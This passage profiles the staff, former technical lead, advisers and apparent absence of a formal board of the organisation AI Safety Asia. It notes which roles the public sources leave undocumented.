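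Philip Tham did much of the work on AISA's best-known publication as its managing editor and lead analyst. Tham also presented it alone at the Brookings event, although Chua was chief editor and more senior. The report also lists three other AISA analysts as contributors, Zar Motik Adisuryo, Quentin Flament and Nitya Kuthiala. Together with Tham, Mitra and the three co-founders, they bring the number of people with current AISA titles in August 2025 to eight. The list covers only people who helped with one report, so the full team may have been larger, and some of the eight may have been part-time or unpaid.

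Anonyo Mitra, the capacity building lead, appears in the report only as a reviewer. Mitra's job title implies that he or she was responsible for the training programmes, including the fellowship that AISA advertised in May 2025, but no public source describes what Mitra did or when. AISA also advertised for a manager to run those programmes, who could have been Mitra's successor or an addition to the team.

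Shi Hao Lee was AISA's technical lead in autumn 2024 and "Former Insight and Technical Lead" by August 2025. The longer title suggests his job had grown to include some research or analysis before he left. The Observatory was his master's thesis, so graduation is a likely reason he left, though no source confirms it. He stayed in touch with AISA at least long enough to review the report.

### Board and advisers

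No public source names a board of directors or a formal advisory council for AISA. Whether it needed its own directors depends on its legal form. If a fiscal sponsor legally owned AISA's work, the sponsor's board was responsible for it, and AISA would not have needed directors. An independent charity or company would need them, and their names would normally appear in its official filings.

The named advisers include Robert Trager, Hammam Riza and the other three panellists whom the Brookings report lists as advisers. Reyes held the same title before he became an officer. AISA has not published terms, duties or dates for any of them, and "adviser" can mean anything from attending regular meetings to lending a name. Trager, at least, took an active part, since he also spoke at the August 2025 event.

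AI Safety Asia said it would deliver the India session with Russell and his CHAI colleague Mark Nitzberg. Russell's reputation probably helped to attract speakers and money, but no source gives either man a role in advising or governing AISA, so they do not belong on this list.
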